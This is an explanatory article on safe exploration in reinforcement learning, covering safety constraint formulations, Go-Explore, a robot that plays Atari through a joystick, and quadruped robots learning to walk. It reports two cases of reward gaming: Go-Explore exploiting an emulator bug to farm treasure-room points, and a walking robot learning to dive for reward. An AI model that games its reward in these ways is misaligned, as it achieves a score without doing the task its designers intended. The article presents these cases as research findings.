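# Safety during learning: why reinforcement learning on physical systems differs from reinforcement learning in video games

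## What it means to be safe while learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error. The program acts, observes the result, receives a numerical score and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Many of the method's best-known successes came in games such as Go, StarCraft and the Atari video games, where a bad trial loses some points and the game starts again. On a physical machine, a bad trial can wreck the machine or hurt someone. Safety during learning, which most researchers call *safe exploration*, requires the learner to stay within stated safety limits during training as well as afterwards.

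### The parts of a learning problem

Suppose a program with no flying experience must learn to hover a model helicopter. At each instant, the helicopter's *state* consists of its position, speed, tilt and rate of rotation. The learner picks an *action*, which is a setting of the controls. The *dynamics* are the rule, possibly random, that gives the next state from the current state and action. They are usually written $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A *reward* scores each step, and is higher the closer the helicopter stays to a target point. The learner chooses actions according to its *policy*, $\pi$, and learning means replacing one policy with a better one. Each flight is an *episode*. A *reset* returns the environment to a starting or saved state without penalty to the learner. This is possible in a simulator, but not after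 a real helicopter has crashed and broken apart.

The helicopter task is a standard test problem. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) uses a simulated version in which twelve numbers describe the state and four describe the action. Wind disturbs the flight, and an episode lasts 6,000 steps unless the helicopter crashes first.

The dynamics are usually the hardest of these parts to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2005) pointed out in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* that the machine fixes the states and actions, and the task normally supplies the reward, but the transition probabilities often have to come from data, which someone has to fly the helicopter to collect. A learner therefore needs *exploration*, which means taking actions to learn what they do rather than because they look best now.

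The simplest way to explore is at random. Under a rule called *epsilon-greedy*, the learner usually takes the action that currently looks best, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it takes a random one. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a flight of 6,000 steps includes about 600 random control inputs. García and Fernández warn that such a rule can crash a helicopter constantly when $\varepsilon$ is high. The other common approach is to be optimistic about untried actions. Algorithms such as R-max treat any action that has been tried too few times as if it gave the highest possible reward, so the learner keeps seeking out actions it has not yet tried, which for a novice pilot include full-stick turns and flying upside down.

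Abbeel and Ng thought that algorithms of this family, whatever their theoretical guarantees, were impractical for many real systems. Exploration had caused the first crash in their own helicopter project. A human pilot, exploring the limits of what the helicopter could do, moved the sticks through their extreme ranges, and the strain broke up the rotor head in mid-air.

### Safety limits, and how strictly they bind

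To state a safety limit, a designer writes a *cost function* $c(s,a)$, separate from the reward, and a threshold that the cost must not exceed. García and Fernández count their simulated helicopter as crashed if it moves faster than 5 metres per second along any main axis, strays more than 20 metres from its target, spins faster than two turns per second, or tilts more than 30 degrees from the intended orientation. The cost can then be 1 in any step that breaks one of these limits and 0 otherwise. A *failure* is any such breach, whether or not someone can repair the result. A *catastrophe* is a failure that is permanent, or whose consequences are too severe to accept even once.

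The same cost function can be used in safety requirements that vary widely in strictness. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven formulations, three of which show the main steps from lenient to strict.

An *average limit* bounds the expected total cost of an episode. Leaving out the discounting of later steps, it reads

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H} c(s_h,a_h)\Big] \le \xi ,$$

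where $H$ is the length of the episode and $\xi$ the threshold. This is one of the most popular forms, largely because it has the same mathematical shape as the reward and existing algorithms can handle it.

A *probability limit* bounds the chance that an episode contains any failure at all:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[\,s_h \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } h\,\big] \le \delta .$$

An *every-state limit* tolerates no breach in any state that the learner visits:

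$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[\,c(s_h,a_h) \le \xi\,\big] = 1 \quad \text{for every step } h .$$

Suppose the designer sets the tilt limit well inside the angle at which the helicopter falls, so that a flight can continue after a breach. Policy A tips slightly past the limit for one step in every flight. Policy B stays within the limit in 99 flights out of 100 and spends 100 steps beyond it in the remaining one. Both average one breaching step per flight, so both meet an average limit of one. If the limit is instead a 5 per cent probability of any breach during a flight, B meets it but A does not, because A breaches in every flight. Neither policy meets a limit that must hold in every state. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that average and probability limits are not equivalent, although a suitably chosen average limit can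 imply a probability limit. This is because the expected number of breaching steps is never smaller than the probability of at least one. Holding the average to 0.01 steps per flight therefore keeps the probability of a breach to at most 1 per cent. But that average limit is stricter than necessary, since it would also rule out policy B, whose probability of a breach is exactly 1 per cent.

If a breach destroys the helicopter, a flight can have at most one breach, so the average number of breaches per flight equals the probability of a crash. For catastrophes, the choice that matters is therefore whether to require that breaches be rare or that they never happen.

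The period that a safety probability covers also matters. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar three-level scale, but its middle level sets a probability for each step rather than for the whole episode. If breaches were independent, a helicopter that respected its limits with probability 99.9 per cent at every step would still breach them at least once in about 99.8 per cent of 6,000-step flights.

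According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), hard limits suit cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a collision between cars or a breach of voltage limits in a power system. However, they require accurate models and make the system conservative. Softer limits suit exploration in simulation and breaches that the system can recover from, such as briefly going a little too fast.

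### The last policy and all the policies before it

Each of these limits applies to one policy, but a learner runs a sequence of policies, $\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$. *Final-policy safety* requires only that $\pi_K$ satisfy the limits, while *safety during learning* requires every $\pi_k$ that runs during training to satisfy them. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, treat this as the essential difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the strict form of the limits to training too, requiring the constraints to hold with probability one from the start.

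Two hypothetical learners show how much the requirements can differ. The bold learner starts with random control inputs, while the cautious one starts with a clumsy but stable hover and changes it a little at a time.

| Flights | Bold: average distance from target | Bold: crashes | Cautious: average distance from target | Cautious: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 8 m | 40 | 6 m | 0 |
| 101–200 | 3 m | 15 | 5 m | 0 |
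| 201–300 | 1 m | 5 | 3 m | 1 |
| 301–400 | 0.5 m | 0 | 1 m | 0 |
| 401–500 | 0.5 m | 0 | 0.5 m | 0 |

Both learners end with the same policy, so no test of that policy could show which learner produced it. The bold learner reached it about a hundred flights sooner but destroyed 60 helicopters during training, while the other destroyed one. In a simulator, the bold learner is clearly the better choice. Under a rule that forbids any crash, both learners fail.

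An evaluation of only the finished policy misses all of this. *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks for measuring progress on the problem. It recommended reporting the final policy's reward and cost along with the *cost rate*, the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of steps. Counted per flight instead of per step, the bold learner's rate is 0.12 and the cautious learner's is 0.002. The paper acknowledged that a long run can average away early damage. If the bold learner flew another 4,500 times without incident, its rate would drop to 0.012, although its total would still be 60 wrecks.

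García and Fernández found a similar split in their simulator. They compared their own method with an evolutionary learner that had won a 2009 competition on the same helicopter task. Their method copies a safe but mediocre policy, adds small random variations, and returns to the original policy whenever it reaches unfamiliar states. Over 5,000 episodes the two collected similar total reward, about −71 million for the evolutionary learner and −76 million for theirs, but the evolutionary learner crashed far more often, always early in training. With smaller variations their method never crashed, but its total reward fell to about −180 million.

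Small risks per flight also add up over a training run. If every policy just meets a limit of 1 per cent on the chance of a crash per flight, 500 flights will produce five crashes on average, and the chance of at least one is above 99 per cent. A designer who cannot accept even one crash has to set the limit for the whole training run.

### Unknown dynamics and permanent failure

The central claim about physical systems is that when a learner does not know the dynamics, and some of the failures it could cause are permanent, every policy it runs on the real system during training must respect the safety limits. Yang and colleagues consider this requirement almost impossible for a learner to meet if it starts with no knowledge of the dynamics at all.

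Learning on the helicopter differs from learning in a video game because two conditions hold together: the helicopter's dynamics are unknown, and mistakes can cause permanent damage. A program learning an Atari game from the screen and the score also starts without a model of the game's dynamics, but it can learn to avoid enemies by losing lives, which does no permanent damage. If permanent damage is possible but an engineer has an exact model, the engineer can work out which actions lead to damage and exclude them.

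| | Failure undoable | Failure permanent |
|---|---|---|
| **Dynamics known to the learner** | Go: the rules are given and a lost game costs nothing. Planning and practice are both free. | A machine with an exact model: calculate a safe policy before the first run. |
| **Dynamics unknown to the learner** | An Atari game: fail, learn from it, start again. | A real helicopter: exploration itself has to be safe. |

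When an exact model exists and failure is permanent, the policy that runs must be safe, but dangerous trials can be run on the model instead of the physical system. Brunke and colleagues describe how control theory has traditionally worked this way, using a given model of the dynamics to derive guarantees for known operating conditions. When the dynamics are unknown but failure can be undone, the learner can use its failures as data. Learning from failures breaks down only when the dynamics are unknown and failure is permanent. García and Fernández point out that a learner that explores at random, with no prior knowledge, must visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad. If the bad state is a wreck, the label comes too late to be useful. The learner therefore has to restrict its experiments beforehand to actions that its current knowledge shows it can recover from.

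Both distinctions are matters of degree. An engineer usually knows some things about a machine but not everything, so Brunke and colleagues split the dynamics into a known part and an unknown part that the learner estimates, such as the effect of a payload of unmeasured weight. Whether damage is permanent depends partly on the budget. A laboratory with cheap spare rotors may decide to treat some crashes as reversible, but it cannot treat an injury to a bystander's eye that way. Standard algorithms mostly do not account for permanence because, as Wachi and colleagues note, they assume an *ergodic* environment, where every state remains reachable from every other.

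A good enough simulator changes the helicopter's place in the table, because failures during training can then be undone. Yang and colleagues agree that safe exploration is unnecessary in that case, but add that perfect simulators are rarely available in robotics and autonomous driving.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) did much to popularize the contrast between Atari and the real world. It lists five research problems about accidents in machine learning, including safe exploration. The paper observes that a bad action in an Atari-style game can do only limited harm, such as losing some score or taking damage from an enemy, whereas a bad action in the real world may destroy the learner or trap it in a state it cannot leave. It also describes exploration as acting without a good understanding of the consequences, so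 it contains both conditions of the central claim, though it does not separate them.

Amodei and colleagues noted that epsilon-greedy and R-max do nothing to avoid dangerous situations. They suspected that cleverer exploration could be worse, because a learner that consistently follows one bad plan for a long time may do more harm than one that acts at random. In a helicopter, for example, the next random input may cancel a jerk of the stick, but a learner committed to a dive keeps descending. Still, they thought that a little prior knowledge should often be enough to tell which experiments are dangerous. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

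Amodei and colleagues reported that engineers often avoid the problem by programming safeguards by hand. A helicopter, for example, can have an override that spins up the propellers to gain height whenever it is too close to the ground. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) describes a similar case, in which a factory arm flails about at the start of training and a barrier or automatic shutdown can keep it from hitting anyone. Such measures work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every possible failure for a learner running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation.

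"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sketches six more general remedies. A designer can change the objective to give rare disasters more weight than an ordinary average does, or start from expert demonstrations so that the learner needs less exploration. The learner can explore in a simulator, although some real-world exploration will probably still be necessary. It can act freely where even the worst action is recoverable, as a quadcopter can when it is high above the ground. It can also limit its experiments to those a trusted policy could recover from, so a dive is acceptable as long as that policy could still pull out of it. Finally, a person can approve risky actions, if they are few enough and come slowly enough for a person to judge.

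Abbeel and Ng had raised the worry about unsafe exploration eleven years before Amodei and colleagues did, first about helicopters and also about chemical plants, which an aggressive explorer might blow up. Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems, but thought it lacked a broad set of test environments in which an unwary learner would come to harm and a careful one would not. Three years later, Amodei co-authored Safety Gym, which has 18 such environments. All of them run in a physics simulator, as Ray and colleagues describe, so a crash raises the cost rate but harms no one.

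## The same games in an emulator and on a robot

A video game and a helicopter differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which differences make exploration dangerous. Atari games allow a closer comparison. Researchers have trained learners on these games in software since the early 2010s. In 2026, a group from the AI company Keen Technologies and the University of Alberta published results from a robot that learns the same games by watching a screen and moving a joystick. The rules are identical in both settings, so any new difficulty must come from the robot.

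### What the emulator provides

An emulator is a program that reproduces the behaviour of another computer, in this case the Atari 2600 games console of 1977. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) connected such an emulator to a standard interface for reinforcement learning. The learner receives a screen image of 160 by 210 pixels and chooses one of 18 actions, which are the nine joystick positions, each with the button pressed or released. The reward is usually the change in score since the previous frame.

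A reset command starts a new game. The interface also has a save-state command, which copies the game's entire current state, including the memory and the processor's registers, and a restore-state command, which returns the game to that state. The copy is tiny because the console has only 128 bytes of working memory. A learner can therefore try a jump, fall into a pit, and stand at the edge again with the same lives and score and the enemies in the same places.

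Speed matters too, because learners need so much practice. At the console's normal rate the emulator produces 60 frames a second. At full speed, on the computers of 2012, it reached 6,000. The best-known program to benefit was the deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that estimates from the screen how much future reward each action will bring. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih and colleagues trained it for 50 million frames per game, which they put at about 38 days of play. Those 50 million are the frames on which the network chose an action. It chose on every fourth frame, so the emulator itself ran through 200 million:

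$$\frac{200{,}000{,}000}{60 \times 86{,}400} \approx 38.6 \text{ days of play}, \qquad \frac{200{,}000{,}000}{6{,}000 \times 3{,}600} \approx 9.3 \text{ hours of emulation}.$$

The nine hours do not include the network's computing time. DQN explored using the epsilon-greedy rule, where $\varepsilon$ fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million of its frames and then stayed there. More than 5 million of its actions in each game were therefore random.

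The emulated game also stands still between commands. Bellemare and colleagues used this to run UCT, a search method that plays out many possible continuations from the current moment, concentrates on the promising ones, and then returns to the saved state to make one real move. It could not try every continuation, since 18 actions per frame give about $10^{75}$ sequences for a single second of play. Choosing a move took about 15 seconds, and each move covered five frames, or a twelfth of a second of play, so the game ran about 180 times slower than normal. The search scored 290,700 points in *Asterix*, while the best learner in the same paper, which had no access to saved states, scored 987. Every death during the search happened in a copy of the game that the program then discarded.

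Saving and restoring therefore removes both conditions of the central claim. It undoes failures, and it lets a program that does not know the dynamics learn what an action does by trying it and then restoring the earlier state.

### Go-Explore: an algorithm built on the reset

DQN and many of its successors failed at the games *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall*. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player earns points only after precise sequences of hundreds of actions. *Pitfall* has only 32 rewards in 255 rooms and deducts a few points for many of the actions in between, so the usual algorithms learned to stand still or move around near the start.

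In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) traced part of the trouble to how these algorithms explore. A learner that takes random actions throughout each attempt will rarely get back to the farthest point it has reached. Suppose a ledge lies 200 exact actions from the start, and each step carries a 5 per cent chance of a wrong random action. The learner then reaches the ledge about once in 28,500 attempts, and it has to reach the ledge before it can explore what lies beyond.

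Go-Explore skips the journey by restoring a saved state:

1. The program keeps an archive of places it has visited, which at first holds only the opening moment of the game. To keep the archive to a manageable size, it shrinks each screen to a coarse grey image, 11 by 8 pixels in the 2019 version, and treats all screens with the same coarse image as one *cell*. For each cell it stores the emulator's state, the actions that led there and the score.
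2. It draws a cell from the archive, with a preference for cells it has seldom visited, and restores the saved state.
3. From there it takes 100 random actions. It repeats the previous action 95 per cent of the time, so that the character moves in a consistent direction instead of jittering on the spot.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive. If it reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the old entry. Then it draws another cell.
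5. After a fixed number of frames it stops exploring and trains a neural network on the best recorded sequences of actions. A recording is useless as soon as anything happens a frame late, so this stage has to turn it into a policy. The network starts near the end of a recording and practises until it scores at least as well as the recording did from that point. Then it starts a little earlier, and so on back to the beginning of the game. The emulator now and then repeats the previous action in place of the network's choice, which forces the network to cope with disturbances.

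The average scores below come from an improved version described in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021). In the "position" rows, cells record the character's location and room and, in *Montezuma's Revenge*, also the level and the keys it holds.

| | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Pitfall* |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Best earlier algorithm | 11,618 | 0 |
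| Go-Explore, coarse-image cells | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, position cells | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore without restored states, position cells | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The human world record for *Montezuma's Revenge* was 1.2 million at the time, and the most that anyone can score in *Pitfall* is 112,000.

To reach these scores with coarse-image cells, each final network needed 30 billion frames of play, or about sixteen years at the console's normal speed. Ten exploration runs used 2 billion frames each, and training used another 10 billion. The total would have been far higher without saved states. In the 2019 experiments, Ecoffet and colleagues found that returning to a cell by restoring a saved state, instead of replaying the recorded actions from the start, cut the number of simulated steps by at least a factor of ten.

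Unrestricted trial and error on this scale produces behaviour that nobody planned. In 51 of the 57 runs that completed the first level in 2019, the highest-scoring path exploited a little-known bug that keeps the character in a treasure room, where gems worth 1,000 points continue to appear. The researchers filtered those paths out. Such behaviour is useful for finding bugs in an emulator, but engineers working with a physical machine might first learn of it from the damage it did.

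The first announcement of Go-Explore started a debate about whether a learning algorithm should be allowed to restore states. Ecoffet and colleagues answered that it depends on what the designer needs. If only the finished policy has to work reliably in the real world, they saw no reason in principle to forbid any trick during training. They pointed out that most robot learning already took place in simulators, because learning directly on a robot is slow and can be dangerous. Their answer in effect accepts final-policy safety as the requirement. They also recognized that some problems have no adequate simulator, so the learner must practise in the real world. In those cases, it cannot restore states.

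For such cases they proposed a variant that returns to a cell by its own actions, and the 2021 paper tested it. The program trains a network that takes a goal cell as an extra input. To return to a distant cell, it gives the network the cells along the best recorded path as a series of nearby goals. Once there, it explores either by taking random actions or by giving the network new goals. Exploring with new goals found about four times as many new cells as random actions did. The variant's scores, in the last row of the table, are far above the human averages but well below those of the version that restores states. The gap does not cleanly measure the benefit of restoring states, because the two versions train in different ways and the variant's scores were still rising when training stopped.

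This variant doesn't need saved states, but it does require that death do no lasting harm. Each attempt starts at the beginning of the game and ends when the character has lost all its lives. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it ends at the first death because of a bug in the emulator. The program also abandons an attempt after a long stretch without progress, since the character may be stuck. Amodei and colleagues feared that a learner on a physical system could be destroyed or trapped, but here starting a new game reverses both kinds of harm.

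Ecoffet and colleagues had the same problem with a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a shelf. In comparison runs with other algorithms, the arm occasionally pushed the object out of reach. The episode ended at a time limit of 300 steps, and the simulator put the object back. In a real workshop, a person would have to do that.

### A robot at the joystick

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a learner plays Atari games through physical equipment. Three small motors, or servos, move an ordinary Atari joystick and press its button. A Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, runs the Arcade Learning Environment and displays the game on a five-inch screen. The learner sees the screen through a camera, and square markers beside the picture encode the reward. The learner chooses among the same 18 actions as in the emulator, but each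 choice sends the servos to a preset position. The whole system costs less than $1,000.

It helps to divide the state of this system into two parts. Let $g$ be the state of the game, meaning everything the emulator could save. Let $b$ be the state of the apparatus, which includes the positions of the servos, the wear on their gears and the tightness of the screws. If $a_t$ is the learner's choice at time $t$ and $u_t$ is the joystick signal that reaches the game, then

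$$g_{t+1} \sim P_{\text{game}}(\cdot \mid g_t, u_t), \qquad b_{t+1} \sim P_{\text{apparatus}}(\cdot \mid b_t, a_t), \qquad u_t = h(b_t),$$

where $h$ gives the signal that the joystick sends when the apparatus is in state $b_t$. In the pure emulator there is no apparatus, and $u_t$ simply equals $a_t$. The game's own dynamics, $P_{\text{game}}$, are the same program in both settings. Starting a new game returns $g$ to its initial value but does nothing to $b$, so a gear that wore down in the last game is still worn in the next one.

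The apparatus also takes time to act. Javed and colleagues measured this delay by displaying a marker for a particular action on the screen and timing how long the robot took to produce the matching joystick signal. It took about 165 milliseconds, similar to a person's reaction time. At 60 frames a second, the game advances about ten frames in that time, and choosing the action with a neural network adds further delay. UCT could spend 15 seconds on each move in the emulator because the game did not advance while it searched, but a robot playing *Pong* would miss the ball if it took that long.

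Several parts failed while the group was developing the robot. Some screws worked loose, so the group applied a thread-locking compound. The plastic gears in the original servos wore out, so they switched to servos with metal gears. In one build, the plastic piece connecting a servo to the rest of the mechanism broke, and they replaced it with a metal one.

Then the joystick wore out, which surprised them, because people play with these joysticks for years. They traced the problem to the servos' default settings, which produced jerky movements. New settings made the movements smoother by relying heavily on the accumulated error, the running total of how far the servo has been from its target. But whenever something kept a servo from reaching its target quickly, this total kept growing, the current surged, and the servo shut down until someone restarted it by hand.

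The remedy was a *high-current reflex*, a fast loop that continually checks the current in each servo. If the current exceeds 1,200 milliamps, the loop sets the servo's target to its present position and switches off its torque for one millisecond, whatever action the learner has chosen. Javed and colleagues compare this to a reflex in the human body that protects muscles and tendons from too much tension. The loop is a simple safety filter, a component that can override the learner's actions.

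The reflex limits $b$ without changing $g$. The learner can still lose every game, but the reflex stops it from continuing to force a stalled motor. Such a simple rule is enough here partly because the builders knew the failure from experience and could detect it with a single measurement, and partly because letting go of a joystick is always safe. A helicopter in flight has no equivalent, since cutting power to its rotor for long enough causes the crash the designer wants to prevent. Javed and colleagues suggest that similar reflexes could make other robots suitable for direct learning, which seems plausible for machines that can stop safely at any moment and much less so for others.

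With the new settings and the reflex, the robot ran continuously for weeks with the same joystick and showed no significant wear. In the main experiment, the learner practised six games, including *Pong* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, in runs of five and a half hours, with at least four runs per game. It improved at all six. The runs took about 145 hours in total, and nobody had to intervene.

The learner used the epsilon-greedy rule with $\varepsilon$ fixed at 1/64. It made about 300,000 choices in each run, so roughly 4,700 of them were random. No random choice could do much harm, because the builders had already limited the learner to 18 gentle movements. They had learned which movements were gentle enough by wearing out parts, and the weeks without trouble came after the repairs. A laboratory could easily afford these early failures, since the robot's commercial parts cost about $400 in all.

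The experiment also shows how long practice takes in real time. Five and a half hours of play contain about 1.2 million game frames, less than 1 per cent of what DQN was trained on for each game. An emulator running at 6,000 frames a second can run that many in a little over three minutes. To match DQN's total, the robot would have to play a single game for 38.6 days without a break, and a faster processor would not shorten that time.

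### A policy meets a second robot

Javed and colleagues then tested how much a learned policy depends on the particular machine it learned on. They trained policies on the six games for six hours each, then evaluated every policy both on the robot and joystick it had trained with and on another robot of the same design with another joystick.

All six policies scored worse on the second robot. Scores fell most in games that depend on precise timing. In *Pong*, the policy still moved the paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball.

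The game had not changed, so the loss must come from $P_{\text{apparatus}}$ and $h$, perhaps from a servo that responds slightly later or a joystick contact that closes at a slightly different angle. The learner had practised *Pong* only through one set of motors, and its policy had adjusted to their timing. This cannot happen in an emulator, because every copy of the program responds identically.

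For two games, *Pong* and *Kangaroo*, the group also let the learner keep training after it switched robots. Its performance fell at the switch and then improved as it adapted. The adaptation test used only two or three runs per game, and comparing machines of one design is weak evidence of how much other machines would differ. Still, performance fell in every game, even though the builders had tried to make the two robots identical. Javed and colleagues expect a larger mismatch when a policy moves from a simulator to a robot, but they left that test for later work.

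For safety, the result means that evidence about a policy on one machine does not necessarily apply to another machine of the same model. A small error that loses one point in *Pong* would make a drone flying through a doorway hit the frame. The remedy that worked for the robot creates another problem because a policy that must adapt to each new machine has to keep learning after deployment, and it performs worst at the start. A designer who cannot accept failures therefore needs safety during learning on every machine, even if the policy was fully trained elsewhere.

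### Robots that can afford to fall

Physical Atari could also be used to argue that the danger is particular to helicopters and has little to do with physical machines in general. The robot's learner began with no model of the servos or the games and took thousands of random actions, and nothing terrible happened. This is a lenient test, because a robot that only moves a joystick cannot fall over. But several walking robots, which can fall, have also learned to walk on real ground without any practice in simulation.

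In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained an A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motorized joints. For about the first minute it moved its joints at random. After that it chose an action 20 times a second and updated its policy between actions. At first it mostly shuffled backwards. After five minutes it could inch forward unsteadily, and after ten it took large steps but could not keep its balance. By fifteen minutes it had settled on a more cautious gait that kept it upright. The group repeated the training four times on a floor covered with foam tiles, and each time the robot learned to walk within 20 minutes. It also learned in about 20 minutes on a memory foam mattress, a thick layer of bark, a lawn and a hiking trail.

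An earlier robot needed longer. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a Minitaur, a simpler four-legged machine, that found a walking gait in two hours with no prior training in simulation and no model of its own dynamics. Its developers left to future work both a policy that takes safety into account and a way for the robot to reset itself. Smith and colleagues collected the figures for several such projects, four of which show how the robots got going again after a fall:

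| Robot | Reset | Training time on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Minitaur (2018) | By hand | 2 hours |
| Minitaur, later project | Engineered | 1.5 hours |
| A1, project using a learned model of the dynamics | None | 1 hour |
| A1 in *A Walk in the Park* | Learned policy for getting up | 20 minutes |

These robots failed in the sense used so far, because a fall exceeds any sensible limit on tilt. The A1's episodes ended when it rolled or pitched by more than 30 degrees, the same limit that counted as a crash for the simulated helicopter. But the A1 then used a separate policy to stand back up, and training continued.

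The objection therefore shows that learning on hardware isn't always dangerous. It doesn't refute the central claim, which is about permanent failures, because the researchers had taken care to make falls recoverable. Foam covered the hard indoor floor, and the robot had a protective shell. If it was about to leave the training area, someone picked it up and moved it. The controller let each joint move only within a narrow range around a default angle. After early trials on the real robot, Smith and colleagues changed those default angles because the new posture led to fewer failures. The walking algorithm had no safety rule of its own, and it could explore freely because people had already limited the consequences of failure.

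The group did some of this preparation in simulation, although it did not train the robot's policy there. It used a simulated A1 to compare settings for the joint controller and found that too little damping made the movements unstable, a problem that is safer to find in simulation. The simulated robot also made no progress when its joints could move through their full range, so the restriction that protected the hardware also helped the robot learn.

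An early mistake shows why the precautions mattered. Smith and colleagues at first rewarded the A1 robot for speed in the direction its body faced. When the robot tipped forward, that direction pointed towards the ground, so a quick fall onto its head earned a high reward, and the robot learned to dive. The researchers noticed the problem and changed the reward to count only speed along the ground. Watching the robot fall was a reasonable way to find this flaw because the robot could get up again.

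Larger robots are harder to train this way. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) still describes training directly on two-legged robots as prohibitively expensive and unsafe. Part of the expense comes from the amount of practice required, typically tens of millions of interactions, or months of continuous operation, compared with about 20,000 interactions for the A1. More practice also means more wear, more falls and more hours of human supervision. Larger robots also fall harder, because the energy released in a fall is $mgh$, the robot's mass times gravity times the height through which its body drops. A robot four times as heavy whose body drops three times as far lands with twelve times the energy, so foam that protects the smaller robot through repeated falls may not prevent damage to the larger one, even in its first fall.

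## Exploration when a mistake cannot be undone

The usual exploration methods do not account for a robot that cannot survive its first fall. Random exploration will eventually try any fatal action within reach. More systematic methods come with mathematical guarantees, but these are useful only if no action is fatal.

### How long random exploration lasts

Suppose a learner controls a machine with 18 actions, as many as the Atari joystick has, and two of them wreck the machine whenever the learner takes them. Suppose also that the learner's own estimates already steer it away from those two. Under the epsilon-greedy rule with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it will still pick one of them by chance with probability $0.1 \times 2/18 = 1/90$ at each step. Its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is

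$$\left(1-\frac{1}{90}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.000014,$$

or about 1 in 70,000. On average the machine lasts 90 steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ it would survive 1,000 steps about 89 per cent of the time, but it would get through a 6,000-step helicopter flight only about half the time.

No schedule for lowering $\varepsilon$ during training solves the problem. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, recall that Q-learning, which DQN builds on, converges to the best policy if the learner visits every state infinitely often. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks so slowly that the learner never stops making random choices, it eventually takes a fatal action with probability 1. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks fast enough to leave some chance of surviving forever, the learner makes only finitely many random choices and may never try the action it needs.

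### R-max and the assumption behind its guarantee

R-max replaces chance with calculation. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, give the learner a complete model of its environment from the start, although at first the model is wrong almost everywhere:

1. The model contains one imaginary state in which every action earns the highest possible reward for ever. At first, every action in every real state leads there.
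2. The learner calculates the plan that would earn the most over the next $T$ steps in this model, and follows it.
3. It records where each action really leads. Once it has tried an action in a given state often enough, it replaces the imaginary outcome with the observed frequencies and plans again.

If the plan uses only actions that the learner has already tested, the model is accurate for those actions, and the reward is close to the best available because the model's estimates for the alternatives are never too low. If the plan includes an untested action, the learner will probably gain data about it. The number of actions to test is finite, so the testing eventually ends. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that, with high probability, the average reward comes close to the best that any policy can achieve within the same planning horizon. The number of steps this takes grows only polynomially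 with the number of states and actions, the horizon and the required precision.

This optimism also applies to fatal actions, which can be tried only once, yet the algorithm requires many trials of each action. With $N$ states, a horizon of $T$ steps, a maximum reward of $R_{\max}$ and an error tolerance of $e$, it needs more than $(4NTR_{\max}/e)^3$ trials before it counts an action as known. For ten states, a horizon of ten steps, a maximum reward of 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 64 billion trials. This is a worst-case figure, and people who use the algorithm in practice choose far smaller ones.

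The theorem remains true when some actions are fatal, but its guarantee becomes empty, because Brafman and Tennenholtz define the value of a policy as its long-run average reward from the *worst* starting state. If one state is a wrecked machine that can never earn any reward, the value of every policy is zero, and a learner that destroys its machine on the first day has still achieved the best possible value. Brafman and Tennenholtz defended the definition by arguing that a learner without prior knowledge cannot tell that one action is right until it has tried the others, so nobody can blame it if one of them leads somewhere terrible. They concluded that their results were mainly of interest where every state can be reached from every other.

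Kearns and Singh had met the same difficulty with E³, the forerunner of R-max. They observed that when the score is a long-run average, later rewards outweigh early ones, so a learner can make up for its "youthful mistakes", but it cannot do so when later rewards count for less. In that case they guaranteed only that the learner ends with a policy that is nearly the best *from whatever state it is then in*. A learner that has wrecked its helicopter meets this standard immediately, since no policy can earn any reward after the crash. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) make the same point about a related guarantee in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, noting that an agent in a trap counts as acting optimally. They also prove an impossibility result for learners without prior knowledge.

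The assumption of *ergodicity* rules out such cases, but the term has more than one meaning. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives one classical definition, which requires every fixed policy to lead to a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. The weaker sense used here requires only that *some* policy lead from any state to any other. A robot fails the classical test if its policy keeps it in one room forever, but it passes the weaker test as long as the door opens from both sides. An Atari game with a restart button also passes the weaker test.

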